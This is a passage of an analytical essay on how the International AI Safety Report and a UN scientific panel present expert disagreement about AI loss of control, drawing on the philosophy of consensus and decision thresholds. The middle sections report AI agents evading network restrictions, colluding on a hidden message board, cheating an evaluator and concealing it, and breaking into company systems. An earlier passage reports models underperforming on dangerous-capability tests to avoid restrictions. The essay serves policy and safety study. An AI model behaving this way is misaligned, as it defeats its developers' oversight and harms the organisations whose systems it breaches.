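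| Published | January 2025 and February 2026, with an update in between | Preliminary report in July 2026, brief in September; first full report due in 2027 |

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the uncertainty is greatest. The update came out in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, as its writers explained in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

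Bengio supports keeping governments away from the text. When the UN panel released its preliminary report, he told journalists that truth and preferences are different things and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example (transcript by the United Nations). Governments approve that summary line by line, whereas the UN panel hands its findings to a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do.

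Keeping evidence separate from policy is harder in the writing. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the shift to AI agents "demands action", and that liability rules need to account for who has operational control. Both statements go beyond describing evidence, though neither sets out a specific policy.

### What "broad consensus" can hide

The Safety Report hardly represents a consensus, since even its chair need not agree with all of it. The UN panel comes closer, as its members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

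A reader can't tell from a statement of broad agreement how many panel members accept any particular finding. Suppose a report contains 200 findings, and each of the 40 members rejects only ten. Every member can honestly affirm broad agreement, since each accepts 95% of the findings. If the 400 objections are spread evenly, two members reject each finding, but if they all concern the same 20 findings, half the panel rejects each of those. Objections would probably concentrate on findings about catastrophe.

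Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, described a process that makes this less likely. She told journalists that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the minimum we all agree on". If that were literally true, the disclaimer would be unnecessary. The panel also wrote the report in only about a month and a half.

Ressa added that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Oppenheimer and his co-authors similarly argued in 2007 that consensus in the IPCC can leave out the worst possibilities. But Ressa also said that a group of 40 moves toward the center, and such a group drops reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. LeCun's view that the risk of extinction is effectively zero would also have been dropped. The agreed text is therefore closer to the middle of the members' opinions than to the lowest level of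 concern among them.

The Safety Report also does not identify which of its contributors disagree. The writers receive comments from the advisers and other reviewers, and incorporate them "where appropriate". The discussion of loss of control attributes opposing views to "some experts" and "others", with references to published work. Readers can use these references to find who has defended each view in print, but the report does not show how its own contributors are divided.

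The two assessments also share people. Bengio leads both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. Three people can't dictate what the panel's 40 members or the report's more than 100 contributors conclude, but a government should not count agreement between the two assessments as two independent opinions. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), a critique of the panel's September brief, lists the panel's "structural opacity" among its four complaints.

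### What they say about loss of control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". They said some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. These groups can overlap, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could call it implausible and still think it deserves attention.

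The account of the disagreement about extinction is clearer because it includes reasons. Doubters argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. It cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the opposite view. These citations show that both views have serious defenders, but not how many experts hold each one.

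The section on loss of control gives no probability, and it doesn't define "plausible" as a numerical range, as the IPCC does for its likelihood terms. The chapter on capabilities does use forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration. Bengio has given a personal estimate of about 20% for a catastrophic outcome, but neither assessment includes it.

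Leaving out a single official number is sensible, and the IPCC's rules would probably lead to the same decision. But the report could have printed the range of published estimates without endorsing any of them. A minister would learn much more about the disagreement from "the middle 90% of surveyed researchers answered between 0% and 70%" than from "varies greatly". People might quote the numbers without the caveats, though, as they did with the IPCC's sea-level range in 2007.

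Both assessments handle disagreements about measured risks much better. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. The UN panel estimates one such fall at about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25, compares this with Danish data showing almost no effect, and suggests that the two countries' different institutions explain the difference. Researchers can test that explanation in a third country, but they have no similar way to test opposing opinions about extinction.

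The panel's July report handles loss of control differently from the Safety Report. The panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report's main passage on loss of control doesn't mention experts who think such an outcome implausible, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's mandate. "Grows significantly" also doesn't specify how high the risk is, so a member who thinks it has risen from 0.001% to 0.01% and one who thinks it has risen from 5% to 15% could both sign that sentence.

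By September the panel was reporting the disagreement it had previously left out. In its brief on the Hugging Face attack, as Tucker and colleagues quote it, the panel writes that some experts consider human marginalization or extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that there is no reliable estimate of their likelihood. This wording is close to the Safety Report's.

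### The evidence dilemma

Both groups present their work as a way to help governments with the evidence dilemma, but they describe the dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues give weight to both possible mistakes, acting too early and waiting too long. In its July summary, the UN panel stresses the second. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further when he introduced that report, telling governments not to wait. At the same briefing, Ressa described both sides of the problem.

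Part of the dilemma is that research takes a long time. Bengio told the journalists that studies of AI's effect on jobs usually take one or two years. The panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, AI would be able to complete software tasks 6 to 23 times as long at the end of an 18-month study as at the start.

Another part of the disagreement comes from who holds the evidence. According to the panel, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share.

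A government that waits three years for better laboratory results on AI might get results that are harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Ozone scientists didn't have this problem, because ozone doesn't behave differently when they measure it.

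The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and says researchers can reduce it by testing agents in realistic environments, examining what happens inside models and monitoring systems after release. These methods depend heavily on companies. For example, outside evaluators usually get much less access to a closed model than they would need to check its honesty by examining its internal activity.

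### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months after the Safety Report came out, the public learned of an incident that tested its description of AI agents. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got around the restrictions on their network access and communicated with other runs that should have been separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for the September brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

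Scientific American reported that OpenAI had deliberately loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to see everything the models could do. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in mid-July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* describes limited damage. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or software, and said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

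METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how a test was scored, whereas early accounts said they wanted the test's hidden answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was limited to specific questions and did not look for root causes. The UN panel had to rely on that review, the two companies' disclosures and other research.

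In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. They reported that models trying to undermine oversight in laboratory tests usually failed in basic ways or were caught. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), the agents passed their work to two later generations, which operated undetected for weeks. The February description of such attempts as usually failing or being caught was out of date within months.

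The broader conclusion may still have been right. Five of the seven abilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control can be compared with the incident:

| Ability | What happened |
|---|---|
| Acting independently over many steps | The agents did this without human direction |
| Evading oversight | They got around network restrictions |
| Deception | They tried to hide that they had cheated |
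| Persuading people | Untested, because they found a technical route |
| Copying themselves and surviving elsewhere | They didn't do this; the models kept running on OpenAI's computers |

The last row matters most for whether people could have stopped the agents. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", but notes that the models never left OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond would call an AI truly rogue only if it had escaped its servers and was acting to evade human control, so by his definition these agents merely misbehaved.

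Whether people lost control also depends on the definition. The Safety Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and in this case it was neither. The panel's September brief defines loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That arguably describes the weeks in which the agents operated undetected.

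### The September brief

The panel released its brief on September 21, 2026, two weeks after Coxon's warning about extinction started a public argument. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control. An AI system must have a goal that conflicts with what people want, be able to pursue it, and operate somewhere that lets it do so. "This summer, all three came together in a real system," he said.

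The Safety Report listed these same conditions in February, but each is a matter of degree. The agents were capable enough to break into a company, but they hadn't shown that they could resist being shut down. Their environment included internet access and relaxed safeguards, but not a power grid or a bank. Their goal of beating a test was narrower than a lasting goal of gaining control. All three conditions can occur together at levels far below those a catastrophe would require.

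The panel seems to have recognized this. It does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one. It also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and says that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

Some of the press coverage was less careful. Semafor reported that analysts said the agents' coordination "significantly increases the risk" of AI escaping human control. The incident changed how likely some people think an escape is, but it didn't make future systems harder to control, and may have made them easier to control by alerting companies.

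### Misaligned agents or careless security

The panel first calls neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson". Its more serious concern is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals nobody chose, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it.

Others think the ordinary explanation is enough. Recorded Future, a security firm, calls the incident a governance failure and says the agents mostly used techniques already known from human attacks. Scientific American quotes the view that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at its task.

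Tucker and colleagues make the most detailed case against the panel. They argue that the system did what its makers built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They say the panel presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery by calling it misalignment. They point to a phrase in which "agent activity" causes software to fail, as if no company were involved. They think liability for corporate misbehavior already justifies action, without appeal to a disputed risk of catastrophe.

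Their explanation of the behavior is hard to distinguish from the one they reject. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. One cause they list is a goal that only roughly matches what people want, which leads the system to pursue it by unwanted means. An agent that takes harmful shortcuts to a badly chosen goal fits both explanations. The company is responsible either way, because it chose the goal, the training and the safeguards.

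Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case about language. The panel warns that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are only shorthand for observable behavior, but it also writes that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group, which the agents called a "sacrifice". The critics reply that an agent's writing is plausible text given its training and circumstances, and does not show what the agent intended. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, criticized a similar framing by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations" (VUB).

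This objection weakens some findings more than others. Investigators can tell from computer logs that agents crossed a network boundary, whatever anyone thinks about the agents' minds. METR's conclusion about the agents' main motive is more vulnerable, because investigators have to infer motives partly from what the agents wrote.

Both assessments divide opinion into "some experts" and "others", which cannot capture another complaint. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the July report defines AI without mentioning the people who build it. He and Tucker's group think the panel is directing attention to the wrong question, and they are not arguing about how probable catastrophe is. An assessment that sorts experts by how plausible they find extinction will leave out such critics, although their objection affects what governments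 do. The panel is aware of the point, since Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

On the other side, 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, treats the incident as a sign that arguments about loss of control are coming true, and thinks a global catastrophe could follow within one to ten years. The organization, which gives career advice, has ranked this risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Like Hinton and LeCun, it saw the attack as support for what it already believed.

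The two explanations make different predictions. If careless security was the whole problem, such incidents should become rare once companies isolate their tests properly. If training gives agents a general tendency to get around obstacles, they should keep probing the new barriers, and more capable agents should succeed more often. OpenAI disclosed new break-ins in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. These fit the second prediction, but they would also fit continued carelessness by the company.

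### Why one incident is not an ozone hole

At the UN event in September, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation (New Vision). Farman's 1985 paper turned severe ozone loss from an extrapolation into a known fact. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents outside a laboratory experiment can pursue a goal their makers didn't want, break into other organizations' systems and try to conceal misconduct. But it is still an extrapolation that more capable agents would do this on a catastrophic scale and that nobody could stop them.

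Farman measured the harm itself, but the 2026 incident was a security breach, far smaller than the catastrophe people were arguing about. The ozone hole also came back every spring, so other scientists could measure it with their instruments. Outsiders can't rerun the OpenAI incident, and the company holds most of the records. Two other laboratories have since disclosed their own incidents, according to 80,000 Hours, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's case was a freak event.

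Ozone scientists could also apply reaction rates from the laboratory to the stratosphere, but METR's figures don't transfer to other settings in the same way. About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack, but that share wouldn't necessarily hold elsewhere, because these agents had relaxed safeguards and could influence each other through the message board. The result is closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 observations of individuals.

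There is some evidence that the problem grows with capability. Bengio and colleagues cite early findings that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in how people reward them, and the panel concludes that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do. But safeguards can also improve. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, points out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of protection, though she warns that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents that are harder to monitor.

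The attack therefore resembles the 2002 breakup of the Larsen B ice shelf more than the discovery of the ozone hole. The breakup showed that a process missing from the models was real, but 19 years later scientists were still unsure how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse.

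## Whether an assessment needs agreement to be useful

Two members of a scientific panel can read the same account of the Hugging Face attack and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 20%. Their report may be able to guide a government despite this disagreement. The argument that it can't depends on three assumptions, each only partly true: that agreement makes expert advice trustworthy, that experts who disagree about the probability have little else to tell a government, and that a government has to know the probability before it can decide.

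### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

In 1956 geneticists on a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences advised the public on the dangers of radiation. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than a thousand, but their report claimed that there was "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, takes this case from the philosopher John Beatty, whose *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how the panel weighed presenting a consensus against reporting its disagreements accurately. The geneticists had reasons to hide their disagreements: they feared that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty, and they wanted to publish guidelines before the Atomic Energy Commission did. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert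 Disagreement*, Beatty compares such committees to parents who hide their disagreements from their children.

People still argue about this panel. *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* rejects an accusation that the panel suppressed members' calculations, and finds that the evidence of the time strongly supported its main conclusion, that even small doses cause mutations. If so, the sentence about fundamental conclusions was less dishonest than it looks. Geneticists could agree that no dose is harmless and still differ a thousandfold about how many people a given dose would harm, though a reader had no way to know they differed so much.

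The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that agreement is a good sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions:

- **Social calibration:** the people who agree mean the same things by their key terms and share standards of evidence.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion.
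- **Social diversity:** people with different interests, backgrounds and politics accept it.

Each condition rules out an alternative explanation for the agreement. Delegates to a 1994 United Nations conference on population agreed on a text partly because it left terms such as "family planning" open to interpretation, so they weren't all agreeing to the same thing. In his review *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller illustrates the diversity condition with an imaginary consensus that secondhand smoke doesn't cause lung cancer. In his example, studies of patients, animals and cells all support the claim, but tobacco companies funded every study.

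Statements about AI meet these conditions to very different degrees. The UN panel's statement that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" does badly on calibration because it has no fixed meaning. The statement that "AI agents broke into another company's systems without step-by-step human direction" meets the conditions much better. Its meaning is fairly clear, the companies' disclosures and METR's investigation support it, and both Hinton and LeCun accept that it happened.

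Miller treats consensus as a joint commitment to let a statement stand as the group's position. Members then defend the statement in public, but not all of them have to believe it. Consensus in an assessment is agreement of this kind, so a signature is weaker evidence of a member's private opinion than an anonymous survey answer is.

### Why philosophers doubt that consensus should be the goal

The philosopher Miriam Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, points to many historical cases in which science progressed without consensus. She is especially skeptical of conferences that experts hold in order to agree. According to Solomon, such a conference is premature if the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion and redundant if researchers already agree. It helps only in the short period when the evidence is sufficient but researchers haven't yet noticed. The US National Institutes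 of Health (NIH), which produced more than 160 consensus reports on medical questions between 1977 and 2013, usually missed that period. For example, specialists already agreed about the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers by the time the NIH held its 1994 conference on it.

By this reasoning, a consensus on the probability of AI catastrophe would be premature. Other philosophers reply that these conferences also answer questions that researchers don't ordinarily ask. For example, someone has to decide which of fifty findings a minister should hear about, but machine-learning researchers don't need to decide this in their own work.

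Stegenga judges consensus conferences by three standards: whether participants consider all the available evidence, whether they assess it in several relevant ways, and whether their opinions end up closer together. In 2006 Canada's public health agency held a conference on whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or also over long distances through the air. Infectious-disease physicians appealed to their clinical experience, while occupational health experts pointed to animal experiments, mathematical models and outbreaks on airplanes. The participants examined all of this and criticized each other's evidence but did not agree, and neither did the experts at similar conferences in the United States and Britain.

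A hospital could still have used the result. It would have learned that nobody had ruled out long-distance spread, and could have asked whether better masks were worth buying just in case.

Stegenga also notes that agreement gets harder as the participants become more diverse, which creates a problem for anyone who accepts Miller's conditions. A panel of worried AI researchers could quickly agree on a high probability of catastrophe, and a panel of skeptics on a low one, but neither agreement would be strong evidence about the risk. An agreement between the two groups could be worth trusting, but a panel that includes both is the least likely to reach one.

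In 2010 Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore proposed a way around this, which Miller's review describes. They think good deliberation needs people who sincerely hold the minority view, so a group shouldn't try to convert them. Its members should instead try to agree that they deliberated well enough for the conclusion to stand as the group's. A skeptic could then sign a report on AI while rejecting its passage on extinction, as long as the panel had properly heard her objections. Miller says it remains to be seen whether the proposal is realistic. A skeptic who expects headlines to present the passage as her own opinion has a good reason not to sign.

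### Who gains when experts disagree in public

The reasons for an assessment to present a single view are mostly political. In the 1950s, officials of the Atomic Energy Commission answered the geneticist Hermann Muller's warnings about radiation by emphasizing that geneticists disagreed. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that political interests outside science later manufactured doubt about climate change in a similar way. *Minority Reports* (Dang 2023) cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policies. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could quote a panel's dissenters for years.

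Hiding dissent also does harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine was later linked to a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* reports that an inquiry found the scientists had been overconfident and their committee had suppressed dissent for the sake of consensus. The affair damaged trust in public health programs for years.

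Unanimous advice can also help politicians avoid responsibility. Moore and MacKenzie argue in *Policymaking During Crises* that open disagreement among advisers makes it harder for leaders to obscure the difference between expert advice and political judgment. If a panel says only that the risk is serious, a minister can present a ban or a subsidy as "following the science". But if the panel reports that its members divide into two groups, the minister has to explain which group the government is relying on.

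Philosophers disagree about whether bad dissent can be reliably identified. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, by Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, argues that treating dissent as an obstacle to policy is misguided and dangerous. In reply, Miller gives three marks of inappropriate dissent: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, it unjustly places the risk of error on others, or it demands a standard of evidence outside the accepted range. Miller wrote these tests with subjects like climate change in mind, where dissenters depart from a well-supported majority view. No such view exists yet on AI catastrophe, so protecting consensus is a weak reason to exclude dissenters from an assessment.

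### What people with different probabilities can sign

Experts who will never agree on a probability can still agree on a good deal that a government needs to know:

- **Which mechanisms researchers have demonstrated.** AI agents have evaded network restrictions and hidden their cheating. In the same incident they did not copy themselves to outside computers.
- **Which observations would raise or lower the risk.** Authors can name these in advance, as the forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did with their cruxes.
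- **The range of opinion itself.** How many experts put the risk above 5% is a fact that someone who puts it at zero can accept.
- **Conditional claims,** of the form "if AI gains capability X, then risk Y follows".

Conditional claims can separate disagreement about how AI will develop from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. Suppose two experts think the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if AI surpasses the best humans at every task by 2035, and zero otherwise. One thinks AI is 80% likely to reach that level by then and the other thinks it is 10% likely, so their overall estimates are 4% and 0.5%. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the experts agree on the risk if AI reaches that level by 2035.

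This condition would not have helped the concerned and skeptical forecasters, because both groups expected powerful AI and disagreed about what would follow. They would need a condition closer to the catastrophe, such as "if AI agents can copy themselves to outside computers and try to avoid shutdown, current tools could not reliably find every copy". Security engineers could test much of that claim without an opinion on extinction. But if authors choose a condition too close to the catastrophe, the claim becomes trivial, as in "if AI takes over irreversibly, people will have lost control".

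A hypothetical panel of 40 illustrates how a report might present these agreements. Twenty-four members put the chance of catastrophe between 2% and 20%, and the other sixteen put it below 0.5%.

| Form | What the report would say | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Estimates run from 0.001% to 20%, with 24 members at 2% or more and 16 below 0.5% | The reasons |
| Minority statement | Sixteen named members explain why they expect monitoring to catch dangerous systems in time | How sure each member is |
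| Conditional finding | If agents learn to copy themselves to outside computers, current tools could not reliably remove them | How likely that is |

A range without the counts would be much worse. "Between 0.001% and 20%" suggests that opinion is spread evenly, when the panel's estimates fall into two groups, with none between 0.5% and 2%.

Dang argues that when a group can't agree, it should publish majority and minority reports together, as the US Supreme Court does, so that readers can see the reasons on each side. The prospect of a published dissent also encourages the majority to write more carefully. Dang leaves open whether groups that allow dissents might produce too many of them, but points out that this hasn't happened so far. The NIH allowed minority reports, but its panels wrote only three. The Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions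 affect emotions, promised to publish dissents from any member but needed none, because it could describe the disagreements in the main text.

Those examples may not predict what an AI panel would do, since its members would know that companies and campaigners were ready to quote them. Dang admits that special interests could use minority reports, and suggests that authors sign them so readers can see who is dissenting. Signatures would help readers notice a dissenter who works for an AI company, but they wouldn't show whether the dissent was correct.

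The three forms work best together, because each supplies something the others omit. The IPCC already combines several. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani describes how IPCC authors seek reasoned agreement instead of voting, state the remaining uncertainty on a fixed scale, and sometimes present alternative interpretations.

### When a disagreement changes the decision

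Even if a government cares only about the probability, it may not need experts to agree on it. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. The catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. If its probability is 5%, the measure lowers it to 4.5%, and half a percent of 1,000 is 5 units. The government gains 5 for a price of 1. In general, the measure pays if the probability is above this threshold:

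threshold = cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × size of the loss)

Here the threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. People who put the risk at 3%, 5% and 20% all support the measure, though the highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest. People who put it at 0.38% and 0.01% oppose it. The decision therefore depends on the gap between 3% and 0.38%, the median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The gap between 3% and 20% doesn't affect the decision, though it is much larger in percentage points.

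The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Loss from the catastrophe (units) | Threshold | Who supports the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3%, 5% and 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.38%, 3%, 5% and 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | Everyone |

Two people who assign the same probability to a catastrophe can disagree about a measure to prevent it because they value the loss differently. A panel of scientists has no special authority on how to value the loss.

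If an official combined the five estimates into one number, the result would depend on the method. The mean is 5.7%, but the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is only 1.03%, barely above the threshold. If the most skeptical person had said 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.65% and the advice based on it would reverse. It is more informative to tell the official that three of the five estimates are above the threshold and two are below.

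#### What the sum leaves out

People raise several objections to calculations like this, some of them serious. One is that if the calculation counts everyone who might ever live, the loss becomes so large that almost any probability justifies almost any expense. The same reasoning would justify government preparations for alien invasions.

Nobody has measured how much a safety measure reduces the risk. If the measure removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold for supporting it rises to 10%, and only the person who puts the risk at 20% still supports it. The measure might even increase the risk, for example by moving AI development to less careful companies. Experts who agreed on the probability of catastrophe could still disagree about the measure's effect.

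A government should also count the benefits it gives up by restricting AI. Growiec and Prettner find that if AI's risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, a planner acting for everyone might prefer not to develop transformative AI. In their main model, extra wealth adds less and less to people's welfare, which has an upper limit, so no amount of wealth makes up for extinction. If welfare can instead grow without limit, the expected gains can outweigh the expected loss, and the planner develops AI despite the risk, though they would still pay a lot to reduce it. Choosing between these models depends on a judgment about what makes life good, which AI research can't settle.

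### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probabilities used in such calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways, and that all of them fail here. Insurers can count past accidents, but there are no past events comparable to human extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a theory of that kind about AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

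They also argue that a good forecasting record doesn't make these judgments reliable. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one was 95% likely to have the better score on a common scoring rule. Someone who exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent record.

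The number is so large partly because only one event in a hundred tests the difference between them. A record of only rare events would be much more informative. If somebody gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none happened, the forecasts would be suspect, because an accurate forecaster would see that result only about 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor could still answer that skill at forecasting floods or coups may not carry over to AI.

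They also object that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from publishing their models because of a 5% risk, it owes them a better explanation than "the experts felt it was about 5%."

Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in the FAQ from AI Impacts. She argues that every policy already relies on a guess about the future, and that a government that rushes a technology is guessing about its harms just as much as one that regulates it. When no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She sees the figures as a reason for urgent, more careful analysis, and doesn't want governments to act on the exact numbers.

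Grace is right that people who refuse to use a probability are still making a guess. In the example, a government that rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 1%, or as if the measure didn't work. But her argument better supports using the numbers to decide what to investigate than using them to restrict anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people burdened by a restriction deserve reasons they can examine, which a survey median doesn't give them.

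The two positions are closer in practice than in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Suppose the measure in the example is better computer security, which also prevents 0.8 units of harm from ordinary cybercrime. Its net cost falls from 1 to 0.2 and the threshold from 1% to 0.2%, so the person whose estimate is 0.38% now supports it. If it prevented more than 1 unit of ordinary harm, even someone who put the risk of catastrophe at zero would want it. The probability matters most for expensive measures with no other benefit, so experts' disagreement does the most damage there.

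### How much evidence to demand

A related dispute is about how much evidence a government should require before it regulates AI. Bommasani wants policymakers to give particular weight to scientific consensus and to rigorous evidence, meaning evidence from transparent, replicable and sound methods. He thinks this would direct them toward technically feasible measures that research supports. He accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, so he proposes pursuing both aggressively.

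Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because risks that are hard to study will look small when nobody has studied them. They point out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985, and so protected the industries involved. They conclude that a government's first aim should be to make AI risks easier to identify, study and debate, and propose 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

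Tobacco and fossil fuels are persuasive examples partly because we now know that the dangers were real. Someone arguing the opposite could cite the swine flu program, in which officials acted early against a danger that didn't arrive. None of these examples shows how often early warnings turn out to be right. History does give a reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more proof, but a self-interested demand can still be reasonable.

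Bommasani and Casper's group both want more evidence, and the decision example shows how much that evidence could be worth. Suppose an official thinks the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%. The average is 1.69%, so the official buys the measure and expects a net gain of 0.69 units. If a study could first reveal which figure was right, the official would buy the measure only in the 3% case, for a net gain of 2. The expected gain would then rise to 1, so the study is worth up to 0.31 units, almost a third of the price of the measure. No real study could settle the question completely, and the risk might grow during the delay. But even partial evidence has some value for an official who is unsure which side of the threshold the risk is on.

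Some measures can also require stronger evidence than others. Suppose a rule that companies must report serious incidents costs 0.02 units and removes a hundredth of the risk. The rule is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%. The median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters in 2022 were both above that, so either would justify the rule. A long halt to AI development that costs 50 units and halves the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%. A government would need much better evidence than anyone has yet produced to justify the halt, but it could adopt the reporting rule now and learn from the reports.
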